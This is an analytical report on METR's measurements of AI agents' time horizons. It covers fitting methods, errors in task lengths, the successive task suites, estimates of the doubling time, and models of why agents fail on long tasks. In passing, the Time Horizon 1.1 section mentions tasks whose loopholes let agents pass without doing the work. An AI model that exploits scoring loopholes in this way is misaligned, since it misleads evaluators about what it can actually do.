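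**The shape of the curve.** In the second row of the table, Barry removed Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks that take a person a minute or two. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon by a quarter. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on such short tasks, so even a few flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve starts falling earlier but takes longer to reach 50%, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and brought the two horizons closer together.

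A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised large values of β, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The 12-hour figure includes this correction.

Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He compared the methods by fitting each one with a family of tasks left out and checking how well it predicted the results on that family. The logistic curve with a single slope β for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope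 for each model mostly adds noise.

With that shared slope, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about two minutes instead of 19 seconds. A minor modelling decision thus changes the estimate about sixfold, which is another reason to ignore horizons at very high success rates.

**Errors in the task lengths.** METR's formula treats each task length as exact. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's likely true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four. Under Barry's model of the errors, the average of four successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 about 80% of the time.

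These errors don't cancel out. Suppose that many tasks truly take six hours but have recorded lengths ranging from two to 18 hours. Most of the 18-hour recorded lengths will be overestimates, and an agent that completes one of those tasks gets credit for 18 hours of work. The problem is worst for the best models, whose horizons depend on the longest recorded lengths.

Nobody can remove the errors from the task lengths, so Barry added artificial noise in increasing amounts, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. This estimate put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 36% lower. He considers the method rough and could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, he capped every task length at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some were still above eight hours, so a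 few greatly overestimated tasks cannot fully explain the long horizons.

The 40% drop when Barry left out the public tasks is specific to Opus 4.6 and its high scores on RE-Bench. For most other models, the same change moved the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The drop shows how much a few tasks can matter near the top of the range, where METR has few tasks.

Barry's corrections mostly shorten the 50% horizon, but correcting for METR's practice of timing only successful human attempts would lengthen it. If one contractor finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours. Counting the failure as evidence that the task can take more than six hours would raise its estimated length, so an agent that completed it would get credit for a longer task.

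*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, included the failed attempts and found that this raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa left out failed attempts because contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. METR's reviewers also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

That is a fair reason not to treat every failure as a sign of a long task, but it does not justify dropping all failures. METR encouraged contractors to abandon tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, so slow attempts were probably more likely than fast ones to fail and be left out of the average. This probably makes the recorded lengths too short, but by less than ErnestScribbler's correction implies.

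This bias could offset much of the error from noisy lengths. If the two corrections multiplied, a 36% cut followed by a 47% rise would leave the horizon 6% below where it started (0.64 × 1.47 = 0.94), and a 28% rise would leave it 18% below. This estimate is rough because the corrections may overlap and ErnestScribbler's range is not specific to Opus 4.6, but it suggests that the lower figures in Barry's table are no more reliable than the published 12 hours.

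ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened their already very wide confidence intervals by only 14%. An error shared by all the human times would matter more. If METR's contractors as a group were slower or faster than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. The doubling time would hardly change, because the error would shift the horizons of old and new models alike. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

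METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, which may have biased its estimates of task length. If the best contractors got the hardest tasks, the long tasks would appear too short compared with the easy ones, and this could also distort the doubling time. This possible bias has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to check it.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

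In its formula, METR also assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Going from three minutes to 30 would then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both multiply the length by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, from who answered what correctly. In the simpler of their two versions, the formula is:

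log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Here α is the ability of a particular AI model, β is the same for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula with a shared slope is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data but never falls. Their fuller version also allows individual tasks and whole task families to be unusually hard or easy for their length.

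The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Both versions predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line give almost the same horizons, so this re-analysis does little to settle how long the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6 is.

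The analysis also partly supports METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores α on a suitable scale, without converting them to minutes, the points lined up almost exactly with METR's published horizons. METR's numbers seem to track models' overall ability on these tasks very well, even where the conversion into minutes of human work is wrong.

Defining a junior researcher's job in hours or days depends on that conversion, but METR has no data on it for work longer than its longest task, which takes about 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight beyond that range. If it has another flat stretch between two days and two weeks, a small improvement in a model could raise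 its horizon from two days to two weeks. If the line becomes steeper there, even a large improvement could barely raise the horizon.

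## Growth in measured time horizons, 2019 to November 2026

METR has measured time horizons on three successive task suites, each with more long tasks than the one before. The best public model's 50% time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6 months. Because the suites differ, some of this change comes from the tasks rather than the models.

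### The original trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* covered models released between early 2019 and March 2025. Over that period, the best 50% time horizon rose from a few seconds, for OpenAI's GPT-2, to about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from three seconds to an hour takes about ten doublings, or just under six years.

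Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the same data, and both fitted much worse. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. In hyperbolic growth, the horizon grows faster and faster, becoming infinite on a definite date.

METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. It had seen no slowdown in the horizons, and without one, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off. This is a good reason not to fit such a curve, but it doesn't rule out a future slowdown.

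The early part of the trend is weak evidence about research ability. A horizon of a few seconds depends almost entirely on METR's single-step tasks, which have little in common with spending a day repairing a neural network. The measurements since 2023, when models began to manage tasks of several minutes, are more relevant to a junior researcher's work.

METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, although the horizons were very different. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a model with a long horizon on software tasks may have a short one in other work.

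### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating AI systems.

The new suite has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, which made the estimates for strong models less uncertain. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of 14 in the original suite, so all the growth in the number of long tasks came from tasks with estimated lengths.

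METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The others were no longer available, would have needed a different scaffold, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows the results for several leading models. The 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's figures as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 80% horizon |
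|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | A few seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 20 min (original suite) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 25 min (original suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
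| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h | 1 h 10 min (Time Horizon 1.1) |

Comparing figures from different suites does not reliably measure growth, since GPT-5's 50% horizon is 55% longer on the new suite. The change of tasks may also account for part of the rise in the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 70. METR corrected its fitting software in March. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes that correction but the January figures do not, so the last step in the Time Horizon 1.1 column is probably slightly too small.

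The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, made growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. In the 32 months from the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 54-fold on the original suite and about 91-fold on the new one. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and to luck in individual runs. The switch from METR's old software to Inspect mattered less, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software.

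METR calculated the doubling time from three starting dates. For the trend since 2019, it kept the original estimates for the three oldest models, which it could not easily retest.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

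With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year. The factor is about 7 at 131 days and about 17 at 89 days.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, because it has no rigid rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that the quantity it measures has changed a little. That is reasonable, but it means the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR selects.

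### Saturation of the suite

Time Horizon 1.1 was almost out of date within weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of its tasks.

In January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at about five hours, Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Growth at the long-run pace would have brought it to somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but by March thought the January forecasts were much too conservative.

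In May, METR warned about measurements above 16 hours. On the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview, which Nguyen and Fithian give as the last point on the chart. METR's running record lists no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Saturation may not be the only reason, since METR has limited staff and does not promise to test every model.

For much of 2026, the chart could hardly have shown whether growth was continuing, speeding up or slowing down, because the longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours. A model that could do most 20-hour tasks and one that could do most 60-hour tasks would both pass nearly everything in it. The lack of new points between May and November is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

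### The November 2026 suite

METR's next suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), added much longer tasks, the longest reportedly taking a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. It also has more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account. METR's update also covers research tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse.

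Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The longest tasks in TH2 are about seven times that length, while the longest in Time Horizon 1.1 were only about two and a half times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The 27 hours should therefore be easier to pin down than a similar figure on the older suite, provided METR knows how long the longest tasks take people. Measuring this is expensive because it requires paying several skilled people to spend five weeks each on the same task.

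Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with a reported 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The central estimate corresponds to tenfold growth in a year and the ends of the interval to about 50-fold and fivefold growth, so the future pace is much less certain than the central estimate alone suggests. Even the upper end of 4.9 months is shorter than the seven-month doubling time of the 2019 to 2025 trend.

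METR measured the 12 hours in February and the 27 hours in November on different tasks, so joining them into one trend would be a mistake. The combined trend would show a little more than one doubling in nine months, or a doubling time of almost eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown. If horizons on the new tasks were instead doubling every 3.6 months, and the best model of November was on trend at 27 hours, the best model of February would have had a horizon of only about five hours on those tasks. That is less than half of what Opus 4.6 got on Time Horizon 1.1.

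The same problem makes Cotra's January forecast hard to judge. The best public horizon in November was close to the forecast's median of 24 hours, but Cotra was predicting results on the old suite. That suite can't measure the November models, so nobody knows what horizons they would have on it.

### Whether growth sped up

The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 suggest that growth has sped up, but calculations over short periods depend on a few models. A weak model at the start or a strong one at the end can make the line on METR's chart much steeper, which shortens the calculated doubling time.

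ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. This was roughly a 50% increase in speed, and less than some had thought possible. ryan_greenblatt had considered it plausible that much more training on easily checked programming problems would bring an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just come out with about two hours and 17 minutes, and none of the large training runs had produced a very large jump.

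Newer models made the speed-up clearer. Six months later, Opus 4.6's time horizon passed eight hours on METR's standard estimate. Using the original suite and models up to the end of 2025, METR calculated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, shorter than either of ryan_greenblatt's figures for 2024 and 2025.

The flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found, between about two and 30 minutes, suggests another possible explanation. A steadily improving model would pass through that range quickly, so its horizon would seem to accelerate even though its ability didn't.

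The timing doesn't fit this explanation. On Time Horizon 1.1, the best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to one hour in February 2025, doubling about every 5.7 months. Those task lengths include most of the flat range. Over the next year, the horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling about every 3.3 months, and at those lengths the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to normal. The flat range should have made the earlier growth look faster, so it may be hiding some of the speed-up.

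This comparison uses only the two ends of each period, and the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's time horizon were 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, the doubling time in the second year would have been about five months, only slightly shorter than before.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported a more systematic test using four measures of AI ability: METR's 50% horizons, a mathematics index, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the results of models released later, then added the next data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve only because it fits data that are already known.

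On three of the four measures, the data gave strong evidence of a speed-up rather than a single straight trend since 2023. Separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which companies train to write out long working before they answer, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine the new pace exactly. It also could not isolate the cause, because around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, companies expanded reinforcement learning and let models use much more computing power on each answer.

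The three measures that show a speed-up are not fully independent. One is METR's own chart, so that result is a better test of the same data rather than a replication. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work without such checks, which matters a great deal for the judgment a junior researcher needs.

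The exception was the WeirdML index, where one straight line worked best. WeirdML asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape from a scatter of points, with at most five submissions and no other tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on work under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

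*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the same kind of data into hours. WeirdML has 17 tasks, each with five pass marks from 25% to 95% and a separate human time for each mark. The creator could not afford to pay people to do the tasks, so four language models estimated how long the median AI researcher would need without AI help. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

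On these estimates, the best 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6. It doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8), which is between METR's long-run and recent doubling times. The tasks and the source of the human times both differ from METR's, so the result is useful support for rapid growth.

The line through the ten models is not evidence that growth sped up. Its creator saw no bend in it, but only three of the models came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's flat result comes from the same benchmark, so the two should not count as separate findings against a speed-up.

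Two task suites can give very different time horizons for the same model. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 37.7 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. Horizons also vary within WeirdML, where GPT-5's were shorter at high pass marks than at low ones. Low pass marks may require a lot of routine code, which takes people hours and a model minutes, while high ones may require a clever idea and very little code. Two such tasks could take a person equally long but differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

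If training methods caused the speed-up, it could end when companies can no longer expand their use of those methods as quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay written after the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but a large part can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

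METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also implies tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by then. A trend fitted to models released over many months would be slow to reveal a recent slowdown.

There are signs of a further speed-up on a measure that doesn't depend on task length. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation of progress at Anthropic, measured on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous 12 months. The public report leaves out most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. This period also came after reasoning models appeared, so the result doesn't confirm the change Epoch AI found. METR's time horizons could not have tested the later speed-up well, because Time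 Horizon 1.1 was nearly saturated for much of that year.

Horizons on programming and machine-learning tasks with checkable answers have very probably grown faster since 2024 than before. It is much less certain whether they now double every three months or every five. The stronger claim, that the doubling time keeps shrinking, has less support. In the thread where tdo quoted GPT-5's results, another commenter compared them with AI 2027, a scenario that included a curve of this kind. On that curve, the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, but Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026.

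### Errors that could change the doubling time

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of 131 days. By comparison, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortened METR's doubling time by more than half, and changing the task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

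An error shared by all the human times would still shift the dates at which models reach a given horizon. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, for contractors who were unusually fast or slow as a group, is about 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would mean models reached each horizon about four months earlier or later than METR's chart shows.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. Such an error would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, a possibility that has not been tested. Suppose the best horizon really rose from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the contractors on the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical experts, METR would have recorded those tasks as eight hours long and found only three doublings, of more than five months each. Correcting this bias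 would shorten METR's published doubling time.

Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect. If METR recorded the 16-hour tasks as 32 hours long, it would find five doublings of a little over three months each. The lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are estimates rather than times from actual attempts, so this error could affect the results for recent models.

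WeirdML gives a rough idea of how large such an error can be. Its creator estimated human times for three of the tasks before looking at the language models' estimates. The models' estimates were about three times the creator's for the easiest pass mark and about eight times for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates made the horizons three to eight times shorter. It also lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.7, a change of almost 20%. Neither set of times comes from people doing the tasks, so the adjusted figures are not necessarily better.

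## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Horizons have grown quickly, but even the newest agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Why this happens affects whether a junior researcher's job is too long for a model. If length itself causes failure, almost any agent with a one-day horizon should fail at a project of several weeks. If long tasks are just more likely to contain something the agent can't do, the same agent could finish some month-long projects and fail at some short ones.

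### A constant chance of fatal error

The simplest theory is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this after finding that it fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve did. Statisticians call the risk a hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, as it does a radioactive atom, and the half-life is the 50% time horizon h:

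p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Under the theory, every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because setting p to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32h. The ratios in METR's published figures are smaller. The GPT-5 and o3 figures come from tdo's thread and METR's original suite.

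| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Part of the gap comes from how the curves were fitted. METR's software still penalised steep curves when it produced the first three rows. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the original data with a different method and got slopes that correspond to ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, close to Ord's prediction. On Time Horizon 1.1, however, Zhao's slopes give a ratio of a quarter or less for 19 of 20 models.

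Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. Correcting for them raises the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 0.10 to 0.17. The ratio would reach one third only if the true corrections were near the extremes of the ranges Alexander Barry gave in his March note for METR. METR's newer data probably don't fit a constant hazard, though the mismatch is smaller than the bottom row suggests.

### A hazard that seems to fall

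Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. When k is 1, the curve is the half-life model. The hazard falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, and most were around 0.6. When k is 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in, and the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon.

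An agent is more likely to complete a long project if its hazard rate falls over time than if it stays constant. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time under the half-life model and 20% of the time with k at 0.6. Hamilton's estimate of k for people was lower, at 0.37, which gives 31%. Ord takes this as a sign that people and agents differ in some important way in how they cope with long tasks. One possibility he raised in 2025 is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

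The Weibull curve fits better than the half-life model, but not better than METR's logistic curve. Opus 4.5's results also puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was excellent, but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. A lower k would have fully explained this difference, but the model's estimated k was about the same as other models'.

### Sorting tasks by kind

METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths and don't record when an agent fails within a task. This can make the hazard seem to fall when it doesn't.

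Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with a constant hazard within each group. It passes 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 34% of nine-hour tasks. The first hour of task length reduces its successes by 27%, while going from eight hours to nine reduces them by less than 5%. By eight hours, the agent fails nearly all the harder tasks, so almost all its remaining successes are on the easier ones, where an extra hour adds little risk.

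Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that a logistic curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6 could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards, depending on how the tasks differ from one another. No amount of extra data of the same type would show which of these is true.

GPT-5's success on tasks of about two hours seems to have depended mostly on which task it was given, and much less on luck during the attempt. If it had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. In METR's tests, all six runs had the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks near that length.

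Zhao used this agreement between runs to test the hazard. If the hazard is constant, passing a two-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing a comparable four-hour task once, because the agent faces four hours of the same risk either way. If the hazard falls over the course of a task, two short passes are less likely than one long pass, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part twice. Two short passes are more likely if the hazard rises.

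Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and found evidence of a rising hazard for the five strongest models on the original suite. This evidence was weaker on the newer suite and disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short task continued, but METR has never measured the same task at two lengths. The apparent rise could instead mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time does. Ord's conclusion that hazards decline has lost its main support, but the data don't establish that hazards rise.

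Success can also fall on longer tasks because of their subject matter. The forum essay *How to game the METR plot* discusses a chart on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long. Only six tasks fell in that range, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training cybersecurity skills. That explanation is a guess, but six tasks mostly on one subject are no evidence of a barrier at two hours.

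In some fields, task length barely predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding, where METR found only a weak relationship, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. By comparison, doubling the length of METR's software tasks multiplies Opus 4.6's odds of failure by about 1.5.

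### Small errors over many steps

Length could still cause failure directly if every step carries a small risk. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula for a model that gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693. Because a gain of less than one percentage point makes this horizon ten times as long, horizons can grow exponentially while scores on short tests barely change.

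Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. It must look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, was almost always right on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns.

Models that reason before answering did far better. When the researchers put all the words into a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

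GPT-5 made too few errors in the sums to explain its failures on METR's tasks. David Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that agents took roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks. An agent that takes 50 actions and succeeds half the time has a 1.4% chance of a fatal error per action, more than 100 times GPT-5's error rate in the sums. The comparison is crude because one action can involve writing and running a whole program, but it suggests that most fatal errors are poor decisions rather than slips in carrying out a known plan.

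On Time Horizon 1.1, the 50% horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In the half-life model, this means the risk of failure per hour of human work fell by about 70% in six months. It is unclear from this figure whether the newer agent made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

### Errors that breed errors

Qwen3-32B's error rate in the sums rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models imitate the accuracy of their earlier answers, because they are trained to continue a text in the way it has been going. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning.

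Very large models could keep their accuracy over 100 turns if the earlier turns in their context were correct, but they still got worse when those turns contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly, and removing the earlier turns from the context worked better.

Self-conditioning would make length a barrier, because one early mistake would raise the risk of error for the rest of the project. It vanished in the versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading agents of 2026 run on reasoning models, so they should suffer much less from it. But that evidence comes from sums in which each turn can be worked out from scratch. In a research project, later steps build on earlier results, and an agent that wrongly blamed the training data may read that conclusion in its own notes days later and build on it.

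### Noticing a mistake and recovering

In both the half-life model and the formula for compounding errors, every error is fatal. But an AI model that can recover from errors can complete much longer tasks. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to about 690, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many errors.

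People's success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, which may be because they recover from mistakes. In METR's results, people succeed about 50% of the time on tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, would be only 0.4% (0.5^8). Ord observed that the actual rate was still above 20%. He also pointed out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

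The evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes is also indirect. Agents usually guess wrong several times before they repair the scrambled embeddings, and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt, while Opus 4.5 passed half. But agents can test their repairs in that task. Without such a test, an agent has to suspect that it made a mistake before it can recover.

### Losing track of earlier work

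A long project also gives an agent more to remember. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three things a model must do over hundreds of steps: recognise a record it has seen before, apply rules to the current record, and keep a running count. Only recognition got worse as the run went on. Errors rose because more of the records lay far back and because the model increasingly mistook new records for old ones. It did not get worse at recognising records from a fixed distance back.

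Adding irrelevant text could do more harm than making the task longer. When Serval put irrelevant text before each step, the model lost count in every run, although it had kept count perfectly without the added text. A list of the codes already seen reduced recognition errors but didn't eliminate them. Within the Qwen3 family, recognition errors became less frequent as model size increased from 8 billion to 14 billion to 32 billion parameters.

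These are small models, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026. Those agents have day-long horizons on METR's tasks, which would be hard to reach without keeping track of much earlier work. The experiment is more useful for showing that a task can be "too long" because the needed information is far back and surrounded by clutter. A scaffold that keeps good notes can reduce both problems.

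### Why agents stop improving

On open-ended tasks, agents often fail without making any fatal error. Their scores level off before time runs out, as o1's did after its first hour of replicating papers. This was partly because models ended the task early, which a change of scaffold fixed. The rest looks like the same sorting effect within a single task.

An agent mostly reuses the same ideas when it retries a task. GPT-5 never passed about a third of the tasks around two hours long. Unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate on them from about half to about two-thirds, and most of the gain would come in the first few attempts. The gains from a pool of 64 short runs level off because the runs repeat many of the same ideas.

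A better model can get past a plateau that a weaker one could not pass with more time. In Barry's comparison for METR, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at a symbolic regression task, which asks for a formula that fits some data, while Opus 4.6 passed on 83% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 also reliably reached the RE-Bench pass marks, so any plateau it has on those problems is now usually above what an expert achieves in a day.

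### What length stands for

A variation on Ord's model accounts for most of these findings. Suppose an agent makes no random errors, but each hour of a research task has a 5% chance of containing something it can't do, such as spotting that a test is faulty. It will succeed on about half of 13- to 14-hour tasks (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5), and its success rate will fall with length exactly as in the half-life model. But it will either always pass or always fail a given task, which is much closer to what METR sees in repeated runs than a 50% chance of success on each run would be.

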